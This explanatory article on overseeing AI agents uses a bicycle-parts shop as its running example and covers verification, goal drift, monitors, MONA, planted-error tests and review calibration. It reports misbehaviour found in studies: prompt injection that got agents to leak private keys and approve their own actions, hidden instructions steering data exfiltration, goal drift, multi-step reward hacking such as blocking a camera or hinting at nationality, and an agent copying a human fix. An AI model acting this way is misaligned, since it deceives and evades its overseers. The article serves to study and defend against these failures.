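An agent may depart from a sound plan. *Magentic-UI* reports that agents often did more in a step than its description said, and could change their approach partway through without going back to the software that tracked the plan. Three of the 12 participants in the user study found that the system had not taken up their changes. One remedy is to let people check actions as the agent works. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match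 the request. Letting people correct individual actions raised the share of correct results, but only from 6% to 23%.

Software can also enforce the plan's limits. Magentic-UI can restrict its agents to a list of approved websites, and it must ask the user before visiting any other. It also asks before taking actions that its developers or a separate model have flagged as irreversible or harmful. Microsoft tested the system in 24 scenarios, including fake login requests and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, and none of the attacks succeeded with the normal safeguards on. When the researchers switched the safeguards off, planted text got the agent to send out private keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

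These tests cover departures that an attacker causes. An agent would stay within the limits if it bought the wrong ticket on an approved website or moved away from its goal a little at a time.

A vague plan causes a different problem, because almost anything the agent does will be consistent with it. "Add gift cards and test them" would permit cards that expire after a week. More detail could fix this, but people may not read it. In Microsoft's user study, five participants complained that plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. Questions from the agent seem to work better. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people complete one spreadsheet task with the planning feature and a similar one without it. Only ten changed the first plan they saw, and only two used the feature for editing its steps directly, but the group answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions.

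The questions brought out details earlier. With the planning feature, people stated 14% of their requirements after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it. But the finished spreadsheets were similar, and the work took slightly longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8). The experiment therefore suggests that questions help make a plan specific, but it doesn't show that they improve the result. The tasks, such as making a household budget, were short and easy to redo, so stating a requirement early saved little rework. It should save more when a late requirement would mean rewriting 18 files.

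Kumar and colleagues also limited plans to seven one-sentence steps and told the agent not to repeat a question the user had skipped. If the agent still needed an answer, it made an assumption and listed that assumption in the plan. The shop owner could adopt the same rule for skipped questions, except those about irreversible steps, which should stay open until she answers.

### Comparing finished work with the plan

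The agent's account of its work is a poor basis for this comparison. In one Magentic-UI session, a participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had added three items to a food order, but only two were in the basket. A reviewer may also accept a wrong result because the agent's approach seemed sensible.

In the second of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The study used different questions for each format, so some of the gap may be due to differences in the questions' difficulty.

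The third study tested a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to evidence in the agent's log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and an ordinary log for the others. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the log to 77% (37 of 48) with the new interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

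When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the difference is probably because the interface showed a green tick for any requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even if the log was wrong.

At the shop, the owner should mark a requirement as met only after a test that doesn't rely on the agent's report. She could buy a $50 card, spend $30 of it, return the item and check that the balance goes back to $50. She should write this test when she approves the plan, before the finished work can influence her idea of what counts as correct. The agent shouldn't judge its own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* lists "self-evaluation bias" as a failure and gives the example of a user who asked a coding assistant to review its own work in the same conversation.

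Some faults don't show in the result. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* was testing a coding agent on a known bug. The agent searched the project's later history, found a person's fix and copied it almost word for word. The fix was presumably correct, but the test didn't show whether the agent could repair bugs. To catch such cases, the reviewer needs a record of the agent's actions to compare with the limits in the plan. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The paper recommends that teams review an agent's actions separately from its code.

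If the result is wrong, the reviewer has to find out whether the fault began in the plan or the work. For example, an agent's code might send refunds to the customer's bank instead of back onto the card. If the plan said that refunds go back onto the card, the agent should correct the code. If the plan never mentioned refunds, correcting the code will fix this feature, but the owner should also add a question about refunds to every later plan that involves payments.

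## Catching harm that builds up over many small steps

An agent can pass every check, follow a sound plan and still do serious harm. Suppose the agent at the bicycle-parts shop may change any price by up to 2% a day, and it lowers every price by 1% a day to keep up with a competitor. No single change breaks the rule, and the owner approved the plan of staying competitive. After 30 days her prices are 26% lower. This is the most serious objection to sorting decisions by speed and consequence, because the harm comes from the sum of the decisions, and none would stand out in an inventory of them.

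### How small errors add up

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed error, the chance that N steps contain at least one is 1 − 0.999^N. That is about 1% for 10 steps, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. To keep the chance below 5% over 1,000 steps, the agent would have to average no more than about one unnoticed error in 20,000 steps.

In practice, steps depend on one another, which can raise or lower the share of runs with an error. Suppose 5% of runs contain 20 errors each and the rest contain none. The average is still one error per 1,000 steps, but only 5% of runs are affected. A reviewer who samples single steps can't tell this case from one where errors are independent, although here the task is to find a few very bad runs.

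Long runs also fail less often when errors are repaired in time. Wang and colleagues, who traced 95 failed runs back to their earliest fault, model a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. If q is 0.1% and b is 5%, a run of 1,000 steps fails 62% of the time without any recovery. With r at 5%, which means half of the errors are repaired if the run continues long enough, it fails 39% of the time. With r at 20%, it fails 18% of the time. Repairing half of the errors in time therefore helps about as much as making half as many.

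Errors also seem to make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models' later steps became less accurate when researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, even though the models had been given the knowledge and plan they needed. After reading failed runs on three agent tests, the researchers estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues also cite an older coding agent that eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place, which probably explains part of that gap.

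According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models managing a simulated vending-machine business made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its history, so a larger memory may not prevent them.

### Exposure, contamination, drift and cascade

Wang and colleagues distinguish several ways that errors persist or spread. Four matter most here, and more than one can occur in the same run.

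| Pattern | Meaning | Example at the shop | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | More steps give more chances for an error | Any of 500 product descriptions may contain a wrong size | 38 |
| Contamination | The agent keeps something wrong and uses it again | It notes the wrong tax rate and applies it to later invoices | 74 |
| Drift | The work moves away from an explicit goal, plan or policy | Daily price cuts take the shop below the margin in its plan | 36 |
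| Cascade | One error influences several later events | A wrong stock count leads to a needless order and a needless sale | 23 |

Each pattern needs a different repair. Using fewer or more reliable steps reduces exposure to errors, but the wrong tax rate will keep spoiling invoices until someone finds and deletes it. Reviewers can detect drift only by comparing the agent's work with the original goal. After a cascade, the owner has to correct the stock count, cancel the order and end the sale.

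Most errors began while the agent was carrying out a step (34 runs) or deciding what to do (24). Another 13 began at the start, mostly because a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task. In 71 of the 95 runs, the agent's working picture of the task went wrong first, such as its plan, its notes or its reading of a web page. A spending limit doesn't detect such mistakes, because nothing outside the agent has changed yet.

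The agents usually had the evidence they needed to catch their errors. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same loop recurred in another form.

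These runs were far shorter than 1,000 steps, with a median of nine steps in the largest group and 33 in the next, so the counts may not apply to agents that work all day. Wang and colleagues also studied only failures, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a contaminated run succeeds anyway.

### Experiments on goal drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a fund in a stock-market simulation. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while news items and emails encouraged the agent to pursue the opposite goal of profit. Each stock served one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades rather than its stated goals. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests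 in line with its goal when undisturbed, minus the same share in the test. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the assigned goal was profit and the instructions merely stated it, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding to the instructions that profit was the agent's only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

A harder test had the agent pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest condition it left a few of the old ones unsold. Models generally drifted more through inaction, by failing to sell what they already held, than through action. A reviewer who reads only a log of actions would miss this, so reviewers should also check the current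 state of the portfolio or shop.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most models drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copying their own earlier behaviour matters more than distance from the instructions. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

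Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. In one version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

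If an agent has drifted, then, handing its full history to a better model may not help. It is probably safer to start a fresh agent with the original goal and a checked record of the current state. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room, where the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. All the models they tested have since been superseded.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but kept following instructions that favoured those values. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure, so an agent that obeys a rule in its first hour may break it in the fifth.

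An agent can also lose a rule altogether. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their history to save space, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that the summaries dropped standing instructions that the agents had reliably obeyed while they could see them. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for basic safety norms, so the shop's agent would be more likely to forget a minimum profit margin than to start helping with fraud. Keeping the rules word for word outside the summary brought violations back to 0% in the main test and took about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words.

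### A review layer between actions and plans

To catch such harm, a designer can add a layer of review between the checks on single actions and the approval of whole plans. This layer needs a record of earlier actions. According to *PASTABench* (2026), most existing safety models judge each decision separately, so they struggle to detect risk that builds up through harmless-looking actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note get the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

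Their monitor records every tool call, tracks which files came from which, and compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction, without using the agent's own account. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps (86%), but only 16 (20%) without its memory of those steps. When it could block actions, the number of attack runs in which harmful actions went ahead fell from 110 to 13 out of 240, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. The agents ran on two small models, and the monitor normally had a complete record of their actions. When the record had gaps, it detected only 64% of the violations.

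At the shop, the layer could start with running totals:

| Running total | Alert the owner | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average price since she approved the price list | 5% | 10% |
| Customer records changed since her last review | 200 | 500 |
| Money spent on the current task | $500 | $1,000 |
| Permissions gained since the task began | Any | Any that could send customer data outside the shop |

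With these limits, daily cuts of 1% would stop on the eleventh day even if nobody had reviewed any individual price. The total change must be measured from the approved price list. If it were measured from the current prices each time the owner answered an alert, she could accept many small cuts without seeing how much they added up to. The total should also include changes by every agent that can set the same prices. Otherwise, ten agents could each make the full permitted cut.

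Totals don't show whether the agent is still doing the right work, so at fixed intervals the owner compares the state of the shop with the goal as she first wrote it. She needs a summary that the working agent didn't write, since an agent that has drifted may report on the wrong goal. Software or a separate model can produce one from the logs. Wang and colleagues judged that in 70 of their 95 runs, an independent reader could have caught the error from the evidence the agents ignored, but they did not rerun the agents to test this.

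Hossain and colleagues tested how such a summary affects human reviewers. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions, half of which were harmful. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the harmful actions. This fell to 32.5% with a full log and the user's original restriction, and to 24.2% with a statement of the combined effect linked to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The difference between the log and the statement is too uncertain to rely on, and the statement didn't help with violations that passed through several files.

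### Choosing the interval

The earlier formula for how often to check a running agent applies to problems that begin suddenly and then do damage at a steady rate. With drift, the harm starts small and grows, so the interval between checks depends on how fast the work drifts and how much drift the owner can tolerate.

If the drift has a steady direction, the time between reviews plus the response time must be no longer than the tolerable change divided by the rate of drift. If prices fall by 1% a day, and the owner can tolerate a 5% drop and needs a day to respond, she should review them at least every four days.

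An agent that sometimes raises prices and sometimes lowers them drifts more slowly than one that always moves them in the same direction. If the daily changes are random with a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation of the total change after T days is √T%. This reaches 5% after 25 days, but by then there is about a one in three chance that prices are more than 5% off. To keep that chance to 5%, the owner has to review prices within six and a half days.

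Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, add the cost of reviewing. In their model, the average cost per day of a review every h days is approximately

c/h + κqh/2

where c is the cost of one review, q is the variance that drift adds each day, and κ (kappa) converts variance into money. The formula treats each review as an exact reading. The cost is lowest at h = √(2c/κq). If a review costs $20 and prices that are 5% off cost the shop $10 a day, κ is 0.4 and the cheapest interval is 10 days. The owner's tolerance requires a review within six and a half days, so she should follow the shorter limit. Reviewing every six days costs her only about 50 cents a day more.

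Estimating the rate of drift is the hard part. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video, using 2,611 interviews that people had scored. About five weeks after an evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software update. The five-week estimate is rough because it rests on a few sudden jumps. Where an agent changes in jumps, a new model, tool or set of instructions should trigger a review in addition to the scheduled ones. A change of reviewer can also look like drift. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent improved over five months (0.53).

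Within a single run, it is easier to count steps. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses an agent that saves its state, works for k steps, checks the result and redoes the whole stretch if it finds an error. If a check takes as much work as c steps and errors occur at a rate of ε per step, the overhead per step is roughly c/k + εk, which is lowest when k = √(c/ε). With an error rate of 0.1% and a check that takes as much work as five steps, the agent should check its work about every 71 steps, provided the checks catch the errors.

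More frequent checks bring more false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of raising at least one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models judged chains of reasoning after every step. They cleared between 18% and 97% of the sound chains, and the weaker models raised most of the false alarms.

A variable interval can reduce wasted inspections. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, had one model inspect a coding agent at fixed intervals. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, the agent solved 24% with an inspection every three steps and 14% with one every 15. On 145 tasks that it had already solved, the interval made little difference. Their system therefore lengthens the interval after each good inspection and shortens it again when the agent is in serious trouble. With this system, one agent solved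 76 more of 300 tasks and another solved 47 more. In the fixed-interval test, the inspecting model was stronger than the agent, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice.

Software should enforce the interval between checks, because agents left to themselves check their work less over time. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), agents checked their work in 83% of their first ten tasks and 68% of the next ten. Agents that had checked more often were less likely to get the next task wrong, although this doesn't prove that checking was the reason.

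### MONA, a remedy in training

A review layer catches harm after some of it has occurred. Google DeepMind's method MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead changes what the agent learns to aim for. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use it against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that its designers would not want and that needs at least two steps to work. For example, the shop's agent might stop sending surveys to unhappy customers so that its satisfaction score rises the following week.

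Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

where r is the immediate reward. Skipping the surveys earns nothing today, but the agent learns to do it because the reward arrives later. MONA cuts off the later rewards and trains the agent to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to invest in the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick. It is enough that skipping surveys doesn't look like a good idea.

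Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each. The third was a small grid world with longer sequences of steps.

| Task | Possible trick | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests | High score, poor code | Lower score, better code |
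| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in a second box | Learned to block the camera | Pushed in one box |

In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from the agent's horizon. In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the published data for a neural network in the third task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases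 and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Whether the method works depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent again learned to pass on nationality through its summaries. The overseer has to judge in advance whether an action looks good and ignore how it turns out, which loses a good deal of information.

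It also limits the agent's capability, because the agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognise as excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in a 2016 Go match, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A longer horizon tends to improve performance but makes reward hacking possible again.

A practical overseer would often be another model, and agents may perform worse with that kind of overseer. Heath trained models to supply the approval in the grid world and saw no cheating, but the best version behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. He trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so most of the shortfall may come from too little training.

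MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing the expected test answers directly into the code. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In January 2025 they considered the method unnecessary for existing systems and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. The shop's owner can't use MONA herself, because it has to be part of the model's training.

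### How far this restores the gap between fast and slow

According to control theory, a slow supervisor can steer a fast agent if the agent's work stays within bounds between reviews and a summary captures its lasting effects. When software can count the harm, a running total with an automatic stop does much to meet both conditions. An owner whose agent sets prices can then ignore thousands of price changes and follow one total that changes slowly enough for her to keep up with.

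Much harm has no such number. If the agent's replies to customers become slightly colder each week, or its code slightly harder to maintain, the owner has to notice by comparing old work with new, which people don't do reliably. Some harm is spread so thinly that no single customer or shop would detect it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives the gradual narrowing of people's choices as an example and calls for monitoring across whole populations of users, which a single business can't do.

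The agent's speed also limits how well the owner can oversee it. If it cut prices by 1% an hour instead of 1% a day, it would reach the 10% stop within 11 hours, possibly while she was asleep. The automatic stop would still cap the damage, but she could no longer steer the prices through her reviews. She would have to slow the agent down or accept that it would spend part of each day waiting for her.

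## Testing the design and keeping it up to date

An oversight design depends on estimates of how quickly the supervisor responds, how many errors the automated check misses and how fast the agent's work drifts. The designer can test these estimates by planting known errors in the agent's work and recording what happens to each one. Airport security services test their staff similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on those tests in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and suggest that a supervisor who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training.

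### Planting errors in actions, runs and plans

A supervisor who spots a dangerous command within seconds may still approve a bad plan, so the designer needs to plant errors at each timescale. The bicycle-parts shop could use these:

| Timescale | Planted error | When it counts as caught |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A command that deletes all customer records, aimed at a test copy | Someone or something blocks it before it runs |
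| Run | A wrong tax rate in the agent's notes | Someone corrects the notes and every invoice that used them |
| Plan | An assumption that the payment company allows refunds onto gift cards, when it doesn't | The owner corrects the plan before work begins |

The test errors must be harmless, so the designer can use a copy of the shop or change only the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. The supervisor can be told that tests take place, but not when.

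Faults that ruin a run usually begin early, so the designer should plant the error near the start. Wang and colleagues examined 88 failed runs, and in 37 of them the first fault came before the step that human annotators had marked as the decisive mistake. A supervisor who corrects the most obvious bad step may therefore leave its cause in place, so the planted tax rate counts as caught only when it has been removed from the notes.

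For each planted error, the designer records whether anyone caught it, how long that took and whether the stop took effect. The test also needs plenty of sound work, because a supervisor who rejects everything would catch every error. The share of sound work that the supervisor stops is the false-alarm rate.

The designer should also record which safeguard caught each error. If the automated check blocks 27 of 29 planted commands, the owner sees only two, and the designer learns almost nothing about how well she catches errors. The designer could test her separately by switching off the check on a test copy.

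Tests also need to cover restarting a stopped agent from a saved state. Wang and colleagues report that, with current software, a restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments.

### How many errors to plant

A supervisor who misses a share m of errors has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all of n independent planted errors. With m at 10%, this chance is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. A supervisor who misses 10% or more would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time, so if a supervisor catches all 29, the designer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%.

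Allowing for some misses, or aiming for a lower miss rate, takes more errors:

| Misses allowed | To show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The designer has to choose the number of errors before the test, because planting more until the result looks good would make the test too easy to pass. The 29-error test is also strict. A supervisor who misses 5% of errors would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, so failing doesn't prove that the true miss rate is above 10%.

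It is hard to make the tests independent. Planting the same wrong tax rate 29 times is closer to one test than to 29, because a supervisor who has caught it once will look for it again. The result also applies only to the conditions of the test, so catching 29 errors on weekday mornings is little evidence that supervisors would catch them on Friday nights.

Plans are the hardest to test because there are so few of them. If the owner approves two plans a week and one in ten contains a planted flaw, reaching 29 flaws takes almost three years. She could instead spend a few afternoons reviewing old plans, some with flaws added. But she would know it was a test and probably read more carefully than usual, so her score would show the best she could be expected to do.

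### How much review a system needs

Planted errors measure how well people review, but a designer also needs to know how much of the agent's work to send them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), which was developed at the data company Scale AI. READY searches for the cheapest oversight arrangement that reaches a chosen reliability, then tests that arrangement on new cases.

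In their trial, 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right.

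The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Their target was a reliability of 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review (first half) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 78% | 84% |
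| Reliability of the whole arrangement | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The third row follows from the formula. Reviewers would have about a third more work with GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence predicted less reliably which of its answers were wrong.

Both arrangements exceeded the target because the researchers had aimed for 81% in the first half, to leave a margin. If answers had been chosen for review at random, either system would have needed about 48% of its answers reviewed to reach 81%. Across a range of targets, 95% of the arrangements passed the second test with the margin, compared with only 46% without it. An arrangement passed if the lower end of a confidence interval for its reliability reached the target. One system, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% with only 10.9% of its answers reviewed, but failed because the lower end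 of its interval was 72.5%.

The main weakness is that nobody reviewed the answers; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. A company using the method should measure its own reviewers' accuracy and compare it with the last row of the table. At 75% accuracy, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not.

Comparing systems by how much review they need to meet a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed 61.9% of its answers reviewed and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold was much stricter than the target required. Comparing systems over several targets is fairer.

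Because the review came after each system had finished, the researchers could try many thresholds on the same saved answers. But a supervisor who interrupts an agent changes what it does next, so testing different interruption rules requires new runs.

### Warning signs between tests

Between tests, records of ordinary work can contain signs that oversight is failing, but these signs aren't proof, because each can have a harmless explanation.

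| Sign | What it suggests | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People approve nearly 100% of requests | They approve by reflex | The agent rarely makes mistakes, or the automated check has already removed them |
| Decisions come faster than anyone could read the request | Nobody is reading | The request repeats one the supervisor knows well |
| The review queue keeps growing | Work arrives faster than people can review it | A temporary surge |
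| Interventions arrive after the effect | The response time is longer than the review window | The supervisor is preventing a repeat |

Reading speed is the easiest measure to check. At 240 words a minute, a 480-word plan takes two minutes to read, so an owner who approves it in 15 seconds has skipped most of it. A high approval rate is harder to interpret. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, which is almost the same rate as an inattentive reviewer who approves everything. Testers can tell the two apart by planting errors in some requests and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

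A growing review queue calls for a quick response, because reviewers tend to speed up as it lengthens, and the queue may then shrink because they are spending less time on each item.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest looking at trends as well. Reviews should take longer as the agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers should ask for more information as the stakes rise. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may be becoming less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse it to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures, so if an owner requires every review to last two minutes, reviewers may just leave the window open for that long.

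### When the agent speeds up

A design can stop working even if nobody changes it. Suppose the shop's agent announces a new price list and puts it on the live site 24 tool calls later. At five seconds a call, the owner has 120 seconds to stop the update. She has improved her alerts and now responds in 90 seconds, which leaves 30 seconds to spare.

A new model then makes the agent twice as fast. The 24 calls now take 60 seconds, so her stop takes effect 30 seconds after the prices go live, by which time the agent has made another 12 calls. A speed-up of just over a third would have been enough to make the design fail, since the calls originally took 120 seconds and her stop takes 90 (120/90 = 1.33). The designer can work out this ratio for each monitored decision in the inventory and see which will fail first.

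Only windows made up of the agent's own steps shrink in this way. If the software waits 120 seconds between the announcement and the change, the owner keeps her 120 seconds however fast the agent works. A veto window like this, or a hold, is a more lasting remedy than cutting her response time to 55 seconds, which would help only until the agent speeds up again.

Review queues can be affected even more. If the agent produces twice as much work, a reviewer who was busy 45% of the time becomes busy 90% of the time. The average wait rises from 0.8 to 9 times the length of a review, according to the queueing formula used earlier for held actions.

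Several events should therefore trigger new measurements:

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new model or a faster service | Review windows, error rates, the volume of work and the share of errors caught |
| A new tool, permission or set of instructions | The inventory, and tests of the actions affected |
| A new kind of work | Error rates and the amount of review needed |
| More agents, new supervisors or different shifts | Response times, queues and the share of errors caught |
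| An incident or near miss | The stage that failed, then the whole response |
| Six months without any of these | Response times and the share of errors caught |

The six months are a rule of thumb, and some changes don't require new runs. Under READY, a company that changes its reliability target or its estimate of reviewers' accuracy can recalculate from existing records. If it changes the definition of a correct result, it can rescore the saved runs if they contain the necessary information. A material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of case it handles requires new runs.

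If a design fails a test and the designer improves it, the next test needs new planted errors, because the designer may have fixed only the weaknesses that the old errors exposed.

### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

The supervisor may also change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's point about plant operators. Catching an agent's mistakes takes knowledge of the task and a habit of questioning results. People maintain both by doing the work, which the agent now does. A supervisor who rarely has to step in also loses track of what the agent is doing, and is then poorly prepared when they do need to step in. Someone who has always used an agent may never learn to catch its mistakes.

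The paper adds that training could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate models on whether people approve of the results. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, agents may learn to write more of them, and errors will become harder to notice. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite evidence from several fields. An observational study reported signs of lost skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and relied too heavily on agents when working in unfamiliar programming languages. Mitchell and colleagues also cite online posts by people who found reviewing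 an agent's work numbing.

This evidence makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't show that supervising agents for months makes people catch fewer errors. An observational study can't rule out other causes, brain connectivity doesn't measure error detection, and interviews at one point in time can't show a decline.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan while it is being carried out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They agree that better logs and explanations help, but not that these will solve the problem, because using them takes the same judgement that may be weakening and no display cures the fatigue of a long session.

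Their remedies include:

- doing the task regularly without AI
- writing down one's own view before seeing the agent's
- taking enforced breaks and rotating between tasks
- giving reviews to someone who does not benefit from approval
- dropping output targets that discourage careful reading

At the shop, the owner could write every tenth plan herself before reading the agent's version. This would keep her in practice and show her what the agent had overlooked. Breaks and rotation don't depend on a tired supervisor noticing the problem. But the paper is a position paper and doesn't test these remedies, alone or together. It also cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

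A company can check its own supervisors for a decline by repeating the planted-error test, but small tests will miss it. Suppose a supervisor catches 28 of 30 errors in January and 24 of 30 in June. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. If the figures were 112 and 96 out of 120, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

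The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Many agents fall outside that class. Under the classification in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but one that writes code or answers a shop's customers normally would not.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

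- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

If the shop's agent stops halfway through converting stored orders to a new format, the old and new versions of the shop's software may each be unable to read some of them. A test of stopping the agent should therefore check the state of the shop as well as the agent's log.

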